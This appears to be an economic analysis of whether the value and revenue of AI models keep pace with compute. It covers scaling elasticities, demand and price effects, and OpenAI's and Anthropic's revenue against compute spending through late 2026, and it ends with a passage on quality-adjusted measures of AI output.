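K is capability, V is value, and a and v are constants. The number b is how many points of capability a model gains when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and c is the rise in the logarithm of value for each point. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

V = v × e^(ca) × C^(bc)

Value is therefore a power of compute, and its elasticity with respect to compute is bc. Multiplying compute by 100 multiplies value by 10 if bc is 0.5, by 100 if it is 1, and by 1,000 if it is 1.5. The unit of capability doesn't affect bc, because making each point half as large doubles b and halves c.

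Cunningham and colleagues put b at about 6.5 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 10-fold increase in compute adds about 15 points. The elasticity then depends on how much each point is worth:

| Rise in value per ECI point | Elasticity (bc) | Growth in value when compute grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 2.1-fold |
| 9% | 0.56 | 3.6-fold |
| 16.6% | 1.00 | 10-fold |
| 25% | 1.45 | 28-fold |

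The second row uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent for the productivity of AI research. If other work responded the same way, value would grow much more slowly than compute. But there is no strong reason to expect the same response, because AI research consists largely of coding and experiments, where models are unusually useful but other inputs can limit progress.

These figures hold algorithms fixed. With algorithms also improving, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year while training compute has grown 5-fold a year, so the score has risen 8.7 points each time compute has grown by a factor of e. At that rate, value would keep pace with physical compute if each point added about 12 percent to value. Each point would still need to add about 17 percent for value to keep pace with effective compute, assuming that better algorithms act exactly like extra compute.

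Value can therefore grow exponentially with capability and still fall far behind compute, as it does at 5 percent a point. Altman's word "super-exponential" implies that c itself rises as models improve. The elasticity would then rise too, and it would eventually pass 1 if c kept rising without limit, but Altman gave no figures from which to calculate when.

Market prices offer a rough check on the exponential form. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of 152 models with their scores on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The price per token was about 3.9 percent higher for each extra point, so price rose roughly exponentially with the score. But models with the same score differed in price by up to 100-fold, and a high price may reflect the cost of running a large model as well as its value to buyers.

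Buyers also differed in how much capability they wanted. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models averaging 0.32 and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens. Even at the 90th percentile of use, tokens came from models well below the best available. So c is probably high for programming and close to zero for routine translation, and the overall figure depends on the mix of work.

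Hao and Merrill instead model buyers who each require a minimum quality, and a seller can charge more when the AI meets more buyers' minimums. Quality grows as roughly the 0.3 power of model size, or the 0.15 power of compute when the developer enlarges the dataset in step with the model. In the most generous case they consider, the highest price anyone would pay rises in proportion to quality. Sales volume rises too, so if we ignore the cost of running the model, revenue grows as the square of quality, or the 0.3 power of compute.

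Doubling compute with the same algorithms would then add only about 23 percent to revenue. For revenue to keep pace with compute, the highest price would have to rise about 10-fold each time quality doubled. Hao and Merrill assume that demand is not this steep, though they acknowledge that people who expect AI to be exceptionally transformative might not make that assumption.

Training budgets can still grow quickly in this model, because better hardware and algorithms make it worthwhile to train larger AI systems. Hao and Merrill calculate that training spending can profitably grow at most 7.6-fold a year in the generous case, and at most 4.1-fold if the price rises only with the logarithm of quality. They conclude that actual growth, at 5-fold a year, is too fast for the second case. But the 5-fold figure is for operations, and their limits are for dollars. The cost of training has grown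 about 3.5-fold a year, which is below both limits. Staying below the limits doesn't show that the spending is profitable, and the model also assumes a single seller and free training data.

### Thresholds

For an individual user, value often rises in jumps. Suppose a firm pays an accountant $1,000 to prepare a set of accounts. A model that does 90 percent of the work saves only $400 if the firm must still pay the accountant $600 to read the whole file and to find and complete the rest. A model that reliably finishes the job saves the full $1,000, so the last tenth of the work accounts for 60 percent of the value.

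Value can also jump when a model becomes more reliable. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's finding that a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task can explain why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In a job of 100 steps, a model that fails 1 percent of steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and one that fails 0.1 percent succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a firm needs 90 percent success before it stops checking everything, most of the value comes with the second model.

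The compute needed to cross such a threshold depends on the model's current error rate. If halving the error rate takes 90 times the compute, a model that fails 1 percent of steps needs about 3 million times the compute to reach 0.1 percent, while one that fails 0.12 percent needs only about three times as much. Under the same scaling law, extra compute can therefore look very profitable to a buyer whose model is near the threshold and wasteful to one whose model is far from it.

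*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* bases its reply to Ord on an extreme threshold, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. For ordinary work, the AI must also cost less than a person. Ord's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum consider the possibility that the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Frontier agents would then become less competitive with human workers even as they completed longer tasks.

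Across the whole market, the jumps in value may average out, because different buyers have different thresholds. Demirer and colleagues found no unusual rise in total use after most major model releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, replaced the previous Sonnet almost token for token. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. But total tokens are a weak test of value, because a better model can be worth more per token and firms may take months to find new uses for it. The steep rise in revenue after coding agents improved looks more like many buyers crossing a threshold at about the same time.

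With OpenAI's GPT-4.5, value seems to have grown more slowly than inputs. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, it was the company's largest model so far and improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but it was expensive to run. Within five months, OpenAI had withdrawn it from its API and offered developers GPT-4.1 instead, which was cheaper and did as well or better on many tasks. Apparently too few buyers had work that GPT-4.5 could do and a cheaper model couldn't. Some users still valued it, but OpenAI could use the same chips to serve more profitable models.

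### Falling prices

How much falling prices hold back revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls by a factor of f and the elasticity is ε, then

usage grows by a factor of f^ε

revenue grows by a factor of f^(ε − 1)

Suppose the price of a given level of AI falls 10-fold. With an elasticity of 1.2, usage grows about 16-fold and revenue about 1.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.8, usage grows about 6.3-fold, but revenue falls to about 0.63 of its earlier level. Users are better off in both cases because they get more and pay less per unit. Altman's observation that lower prices "lead to much more use" is consistent with both cases.

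This also affects comparisons with inference compute. If the price fell because chips became cheaper and each use still takes the same number of operations, the seller in the first case performs 16 times as many operations for 1.6 times the revenue. The elasticity of revenue with respect to inference compute is then only about 0.17, even though the experience got no worse for any user.

Current estimates of the price elasticity of demand are too close to 1 to settle which case applies. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 1.1, with a standard error of 0.22, from price differences between companies that run the same openly available model. Part of that response is customers switching to cheaper sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market is smaller, at least in the short run, though it may grow over several years as firms find new uses for cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026),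 a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price, although very low prices for some models led people to use more tokens in total.

Better models change what people ask for, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell. But its estimates disagree on whether lower prices raise or lower tokens per request, partly because users bring their most complex work to the most capable models. And although tokens per request nearly tripled, the value of each request may not have.

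### Growth per unit of research

Economists have a different way of testing whether output keeps up with inputs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the progress made per researcher, has fallen in several fields. They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Their best-known example is the density of transistors on computer chips, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. By 2017, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start, so research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 percent a year. It also fell in research on crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a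 whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

This ratio and an elasticity can lead to opposite conclusions. Chip density that doubles every two years grows about a million-fold in forty years. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, which gives an elasticity of about 4.8, so density grew far faster than research effort. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate, which is a much harder test. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned whether percentage growth should be the benchmark.

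If an industry grows at a steady rate while adding inputs, its growth rate per unit of input will fall. Suppose AI's value grew 5-fold every year while compute grew 4-fold. Value would outpace compute, with an elasticity of 1.16. But the growth rate would stay the same while compute quadrupled, so the growth rate per unit of compute would fall by three quarters every year. By this measure, AI could therefore show "diminishing returns" even while each unit of compute yielded more value than before.

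To apply the method to AI, researchers would need a consistent measure of output over time, such as algorithmic efficiency or the quality-adjusted value of AI services, and would need to match it with the research that produced it. Bloom and colleagues prefer to study individual products, since total research may rise just because firms spread it over more products. But AI companies don't publish separate research budgets for products such as coding agents and chat.

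Research effort is harder to measure. Dividing spending by wages works when most of the money goes to wages, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose research spending doubles while wages rise 10 percent and the price of compute falls 30 percent. Dividing by wages alone gives a 1.8-fold rise in effort, while dividing by a price index weighted one-third on wages and two-thirds on compute gives a rise of about 2.5-fold.

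Cunningham and colleagues found no price index that suits AI research, and they ask companies to publish their own indexes and their total research spending. They also found no data on how much companies spend running AI models to do research. The missing data matters more now because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

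## Company revenue compared with compute

From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew about as fast as the electrical power of its data centres but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than spending on compute, and much faster at Anthropic. Revenue growth at both companies then slowed in the second half of 2026, while Anthropic's spending on compute kept rising. Most of the figures come from the companies' own statements or from leaks, and on their own they don't show whether the compute generated the revenue.

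### OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer published the best-known comparison, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). It sets the company's computing capacity, in gigawatts of power, beside its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year (also called the revenue run rate). The last column of the table below divides annualised revenue by Epoch AI's estimates of the same capacity in H100-equivalents.

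| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $11,500 |

Capacity grew 9.5-fold over the two years and revenue 10-fold, so

elasticity = ln 10 / ln 9.5 ≈ 1.02

Friar concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The match may be less exact than it looks, because a reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. From that rounding alone, the elasticity could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1.

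Gigawatts also understate the growth in compute, because newer chips are more efficient. If efficiency doubled over the period, computing power grew 19-fold and the elasticity is about 0.78. Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents imply that efficiency rose about 1.8-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.81. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is uncertain, so the elasticity could range from 0.75 to 0.92. Revenue therefore probably grew more slowly than computing power.

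The elasticity falls much further, to 0.46, if better algorithms count as extra compute. With algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year, OpenAI's effective compute grew about 150-fold. However, the 3-fold rate describes training and may not apply to OpenAI's other uses of its chips.

The starting year can matter more than the unit. In 2022, OpenAI had revenue of $28 million and was expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data, according to a news report cited in *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). In 2025, its revenue was $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), and Epoch AI expected its cloud computing bill to exceed $15 billion. Spending therefore grew about 36-fold from 2022 to 2025 and revenue about 467-fold, an elasticity of 1.7. ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022, so much of the revenue growth came from OpenAI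 having a popular product to sell. Friar's series starts a year later and leaves out the first year of this growth.

Inference took a growing share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so revenue grew more slowly relative to inference compute than to total compute. If inference took 40 percent of the total in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, then inference compute grew 5.6-fold while revenue grew 3.3-fold, and the elasticity of revenue with respect to inference compute is 0.70.

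### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic up to late 2026

Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and grew much faster as it caught up, so neither company alone is a good guide to the industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) therefore adds the two companies' revenue run rates. The last row of the table below extends the series with later reports.

| Date | Combined run rate | Annual rate of growth since the previous date |
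|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | about 2.4-fold |

The $131 billion consists of about $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic reported its figure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission shortly before its shares began trading in November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic calculates this run rate by annualising 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, and nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year. A growing company's run rate is normally higher than its annualised quarterly revenue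 because the run rate is based on the latest month.

OpenAI's figure has a weaker source, a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below its internal expectations, which must have been a little over $60 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown 50 percent from the second quarter to the third, so the halt was abrupt. The run rate is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, according to Landymore.

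Anthropic slowed as well, though much less. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in late May, and You and Bye put it at $65 billion at the end of July. The run rate grew about 17 percent a month between those dates and about 8 percent a month from then to the end of October. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts in such reports are too uncertain for precise calculations over short periods. Still, a fall from 7.5-fold to 2.4-fold growth is probably too large to result from misdated reports alone.

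People can also misreport growth rates for short periods. InterCapital writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described 80-fold growth in the first quarter of 2026, but by InterCapital's own figures the run rate roughly tripled, from $9 billion to about $30 billion. A company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year, so Amodei was probably quoting an annual rate. According to a New York Times headline that Parekh quotes in *AI*, Amodei said Anthropic could grow 80 times that year, which supports this reading.

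### Gross and net revenue

In late September 2026, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's revenue run rate was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The higher figure came from investor information that restated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method, so the correction did not reflect any lost sales.

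Anthropic and OpenAI record some revenue differently when a customer buys their AI services through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Suppose the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $25. Anthropic records revenue of $100 and an expense of $25, which is gross accounting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $75 it receives, which is net accounting. Both methods give the same profit and comply with American accounting rules. The choice between them depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

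Switching between the net and gross methods can make growth look larger than it was. You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in August, on the net basis. Comparing that with the gross figure of $70 billion for September would suggest growth of up to 75 percent in about a month, when the like-for-like rise was at most 25 percent. Using the same method for both companies also changes how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. On the gross basis, OpenAI's $70 billion in September was fairly close to the $81 billion that Anthropic reported for October, whereas the usual figures put OpenAI more than $30 billion behind.

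A company's gross and net revenue can grow at different rates if its mix of sales changes, even if its accounting method stays the same. For example, suppose a developer has $100 of direct sales in one year. The next year, it has $100 of direct sales and $200 of sales through a cloud company that keeps 30 percent. Its gross revenue has tripled, while its net revenue has grown 2.4-fold. If its compute also tripled, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is 1 for gross revenue and 0.80 for net revenue.

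You and Bye's combined series has a milder form of this problem because it adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. Anthropic's share of the total rose from about 4 percent at the start of 2024 to about 62 percent by the end of October 2026, so gross revenue makes up a growing part of the series. If cloud companies kept a fifth of all Anthropic's gross revenue, removing their share would lower the elasticity for the whole period by only about 3 percent.

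Revenue and compute figures must cover the same sales to be comparable, which is difficult when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from these sales until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now receives none, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's net revenue therefore no longer includes these sales, even if customers use the models as much as before. Comparing the value of OpenAI's models with their compute would require counting both Microsoft's sales and the chips that serve them.

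### Revenue compared with spending on compute

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4-fold a year, while OpenAI's has grown about 3-fold. Epoch AI fitted trends to revenue reports from before Anthropic overtook OpenAI and found that revenue grew 10-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI. These rates give elasticities of revenue with respect to spending of about 1.66 for Anthropic and 1.11 for OpenAI. There was weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to 7-fold a year after July 2025, which would lower its elasticity to 1.40.

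The combined series shows how much the answer changes from year to year. If the two companies' joint spending grew between 3-fold and 4-fold a year throughout, the elasticity was

- 0.82 to 1.03 in 2024
- 1.12 to 1.41 in 2025
- 1.45 to 1.83 from January to August 2026
- 0.64 to 0.81 from August to the end of October 2026

Revenue therefore roughly kept pace with spending in 2024, outgrew it for the next year and a half, and then fell behind for a few months. The ranges assume that spending grew steadily, which it surely didn't, so the last two ranges are especially rough. Revenue also outgrew training data over 2024 and 2025, growing about 3.8-fold a year while the number of tokens in training datasets grew 2.5-fold. That gives an elasticity of about 1.45, ignoring data quality.

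Anthropic's figures show a similar reversal. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $1.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Compute and infrastructure spending was 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 percent in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, also reports the 58 percent figure.

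Between those two quarters, revenue grew 1.47-fold and spending on compute about 1.78-fold, so the elasticity was 0.66. Part of the extra spending paid for higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't say how much more. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, the quantity of compute grew about 1.48-fold. The elasticity with respect to quantity would then be 0.97, and revenue would have almost kept up with the quantity of compute.

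OpenAI's ratio of compute spending to revenue is higher. Its reported cloud bill of over $15 billion in 2025 exceeded its revenue of $13.07 billion, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its annualized revenue was just above $20 billion at the start of 2026 and reached $50 billion only around September, so if OpenAI spends what it planned, its compute spending will almost certainly exceed its revenue again.

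### Training, inference and losses

Spending on inference should bring in revenue at once, while spending on training pays off later, if at all. Few companies publish how much they spend on each. Epoch AI estimated the split for Anthropic from news reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents for their January 2026 share listings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
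|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500 million | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research and training compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Revenue per dollar of inference compute | $1.67 | $1.39 | $3.00 |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

All three companies earned more than they spent on inference, and all three spent more on research and training than on inference. Z.ai had the highest revenue per dollar of inference but the lowest per dollar of total compute, because it spread its research costs over few sales. Epoch AI describes the Anthropic column as somewhat speculative. It is based on a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which means 40 percent of revenue was left after the direct cost of serving customers.

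A model costs the same to train however many people use it, so revenue can grow faster than total compute even if revenue per query stays the same. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on training and $2 billion on inference and has revenue of $3 billion. A year later, it has three times as many customers at the same prices, so it spends $6 billion on inference and has revenue of $9 billion, with training still at $4 billion. Total compute has grown 1.67-fold and revenue 3-fold, an elasticity of 2.15, but revenue per dollar of inference is still $1.50. This may explain part of Anthropic's high elasticity. If a developer suddenly doubled its training budget, the effect would be the opposite, because its compute would rise months before the new model could bring in any revenue.

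Investors have paid for most of the gap at OpenAI. In 2025 the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors relay these figures from OpenAI's audited results, which the journalist Ed Zitron first reported and the Financial Times verified. Landymore reports a further operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, and Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026.

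Anthropic has come much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

Anthropic's operating result is more useful for a comparison with compute than its net losses, which are far larger but a poor measure of the cost of AI. In the third quarter, its net loss was $23.3 billion, but its operating loss, which already includes computing costs, was only $567 million. Computing costs therefore can't explain most of the net loss, although Rubio-Licht (2026) attributes it largely to them in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes an earlier net loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of Anthropic's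 shares, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued to investors. A similar revaluation probably accounts for most of the third-quarter loss.

### What selling below cost does to the measure

A company can lose money overall and still earn more from its customers than it spends on serving them. Anthropic seems to have done so in 2025, as its revenue was about 1.7 times its inference bill. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gross margin is probably well above 20 percent, so this may be true of OpenAI too. These figures are averages, though, so a company can still lose money on its heaviest subscribers.

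If a company sells below the cost of inference, the discount inflates compute more than revenue. Suppose it charges $60 for usage that takes $100 of inference compute. If it raised the price to $100, customers would buy about 43 percent less, assuming a price elasticity of demand of 1.1, as Demirer and colleagues estimated. Revenue would fall only from $60 to $57, but the inference bill would fall from $100 to $57. A company that gradually withdraws such a discount can therefore show revenue outpacing compute even if its product never improves. Deepening discounts to win customers has the opposite effect.

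Revenue from a discounted service doesn't overstate what the service is worth to its buyers, because they choose to buy it. But a discount can hide that the service is worth less than it costs to provide. Suppose a customer pays $60 for a service that is worth $80 to them and takes $100 of compute to produce. The customer gains $20, but the compute cost $20 more than the service was worth. Revenue growth shows that customers want more at the current price, but not that they would pay the full cost, so it can't establish that the compute was worth buying.

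If free use grows faster than paid use, revenue can fall behind compute even while economic value keeps up with it. OpenAI serves many people who pay nothing, and all the computing used to answer their questions counts as inference compute. Advertising recovers some of the cost.

### Compute as a limit on sales

Friar explains OpenAI's figures by saying that the company could have sold more with more compute. Friar is in charge of raising money for that compute and so has an interest in this view, but there is independent evidence for it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were on track to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year.

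Anthropic's short-term contracts are better evidence, since it paid a premium for them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, say Anthropic buys this compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. A company with idle chips would have no reason to sign such contracts. But Anthropic may have wanted some of the capacity for research, in which case the premium doesn't prove that it was turning customers away.

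The two companies' histories fit this explanation less well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, on Epoch AI's median estimates, and Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI promoted this lead to investors. If compute were the main limit on sales, OpenAI was in the better position. Yet over the next ten months, Anthropic's run rate grew 9-fold and OpenAI's about 2.5-fold. The trends in their compute spending, 4-fold and 3-fold a year, are much too similar to explain that difference.

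OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is also hard to explain by a compute shortage. According to Landymore, insiders blamed it on customers who hadn't increased their spending. If other customers had been waiting for capacity, OpenAI could have sold it to them instead. Compute probably limited sales at some times, such as during Anthropic's rapid growth in spring 2026, and demand probably limited them at others.

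### Revenue as a source of compute

Higher revenue also lets companies buy more compute. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion of why the two companies may come to control most of the world's usable computing power. They earn more from each unit of compute than other buyers do, so they can outbid those buyers.

Funding for compute often comes before the revenue that could pay for it. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project and found that lenders had arranged much of it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply. This timing doesn't show that the compute caused the later sales, because the lenders were betting on future revenue and may just have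 predicted it correctly.

Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. Its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, about 11 times its run rate, and it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic uses less capacity, according to EconoTimes. Its customers, however, mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract, according to Rubio-Licht. Anthropic can't easily cut its compute spending if sales disappoint, so in the next few years, unexpected changes in revenue will affect the elasticity much more than spending.

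### Better models as a common cause

A better model can raise sales and persuade investors to pay for more compute. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 began when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it to the arrival of ChatGPT, when revenue also jumped and growth then slowed to threefold a year.

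Both slowdowns in 2026 also fit this explanation. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a time when customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by a rival model from OpenAI. Later in the autumn, the Wall Street Journal report attributed OpenAI's stall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Both judgements were made after the event, and observers can nearly always find an unpopular model to explain a bad quarter. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI over the summer.

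In both accounts, the important factor was a model's quality relative to its competitors. A company can therefore gain revenue by taking a rival's customers, which adds much less to the total value of AI than to the company's own sales. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was winning market share during the same period. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues together cancels out the effect of customers switching between them, but not the effect of customers leaving for Google or for models that anyone can download and run.

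You and Bye also separate progress in the models from diffusion, the spread of existing models to new users and new uses. Diffusion would raise revenue for some time even if the models stopped improving. Anthropic reported in its filing a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, so Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much. Its quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold in the year, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. They may have spent more because the models got better, or because a trial in one department spread to the rest of the firm.

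Developers use compute to make better models, so a better model isn't a wholly separate cause of revenue. Compute used for research in one year may bring in revenue the next year through a better model, while compute used for inference brings in revenue the same day. Comparing total compute with revenue at the same date mixes the two effects and can't measure either.

### Data that could separate the explanations

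Each explanation predicts a different order of events. If inference compute limits sales, revenue should rise within weeks after new capacity comes online, without a new model or a price cut, and the company should refuse fewer requests. Testing this requires monthly figures for capacity, split between paid use, free use and research, and records of refused or delayed requests. The most informative cases would be delays in adding capacity that are unrelated to demand, such as a late power connection at a data centre. If SpaceX withdrew its capacity for its own reasons, Anthropic's sales over the following months would provide a similar test.

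If revenue drives purchases of compute, unexpected revenue should lead to new orders. Testing this requires the company's sales forecasts and the dates on which it signed its contracts, since delivery can follow years later. Sales that match a forecast provide little evidence, because the company has already ordered compute for them. OpenAI's 20 percent shortfall in November 2026 is therefore a useful test. If the company now cuts or postpones its orders, that would suggest revenue drives its purchases. If it carries on as planned, either investors are covering the shortfall or its contracts largely prevent it from cutting back.

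If better models drive sales, revenue should jump after a release while capacity stays the same, and it should jump most in the products that the new model improves. A better coding model should raise revenue from programmers before it affects anyone else. This calls for weekly revenue by product and by model. A researcher could then estimate an equation such as

growth of revenue = a × growth of inference compute + b × gain in model quality + growth from diffusion

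Any estimates of a and b would be very unreliable, because there are only two large companies and about three years of figures, and compute and quality have risen together. Public data are far too sparse to produce even unreliable estimates. In September 2025, Epoch AI's collection held 30 reports of revenue but only 11 of spending on compute, for seven companies.

The companies themselves could get much better evidence by raising usage limits for a random group of customers and comparing their spending with everyone else's. This would show how much revenue extra inference compute brings in when the model, price and sales effort stay the same.

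## AI output adjusted for falling prices

Revenue understates growth in AI output because a dollar buys more AI each year. Someone who spent $20 a month on AI in both 2023 and 2025 could have had much better answers in 2025, but the seller's revenue from that customer would have stayed the same. Statisticians correct for this by dividing spending by a deflator, a price index for output of a fixed quality. If spending doubles while the price of a given quality halves, quality-adjusted output has quadrupled.

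In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Anton Korinek (University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute) and Patrick McKelvey (Bank of Canada) applied this method to all AI production in the United States. They estimate that quality-adjusted output grew about 24-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing capacity grew about 3-fold. Because they calculate output from compute, the gap between the two comes from their price adjustments and not from any observation of what users gained.

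### From electricity to spending

Nobody publishes a total for American spending on AI computing, and many of the largest users own their chips and pay no rent. Korinek and McKelvey therefore start from electricity, because for a given mix of chips, the amount of computing is proportional to the power drawn. They calculate how many hours each type of chip ran from its power rating, its share of the total stock, and projections of data centres' electricity use by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

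The calculation then multiplies the hours by the hourly rent for such a chip. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 megawatt-hours and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt. The chips ran for a million hours in total, so at a rent of $2 an hour the computing was worth $2 million. The calculation counts this rent even when a company owns its chips, much as national accounts impute rent to homeowners.

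| Year | Imputed spending | Compute, in H100-equivalents | Spending per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $36.9 billion | 1.09 million | $33,900 |
| 2024 | $90.5 billion | 3.41 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | $219.2 billion | 10.7 million | $20,500 |

Spending grew by a factor of about 2.44 a year and compute by a factor of about 3.13. The last column, estimated spending divided by estimated compute, therefore falls by more than a fifth each year.

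That fall comes entirely from newer chips that offer more performance per dollar, because Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent on each type of chip constant over time. If rents on existing chips had also fallen by 20 percent in 2025, spending would have grown only about 1.9-fold that year. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures also rest partly on a forecast.

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. By this measure, global spending grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. The estimates match fairly closely for 2025 but only loosely for 2024.

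### The price of an answer

Training and inference need separate deflators, so Korinek and McKelvey have to divide compute between them. They assume an equal split, counting experiments and synthetic data generation as training. The evidence for an equal split is thin. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025, but *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs.

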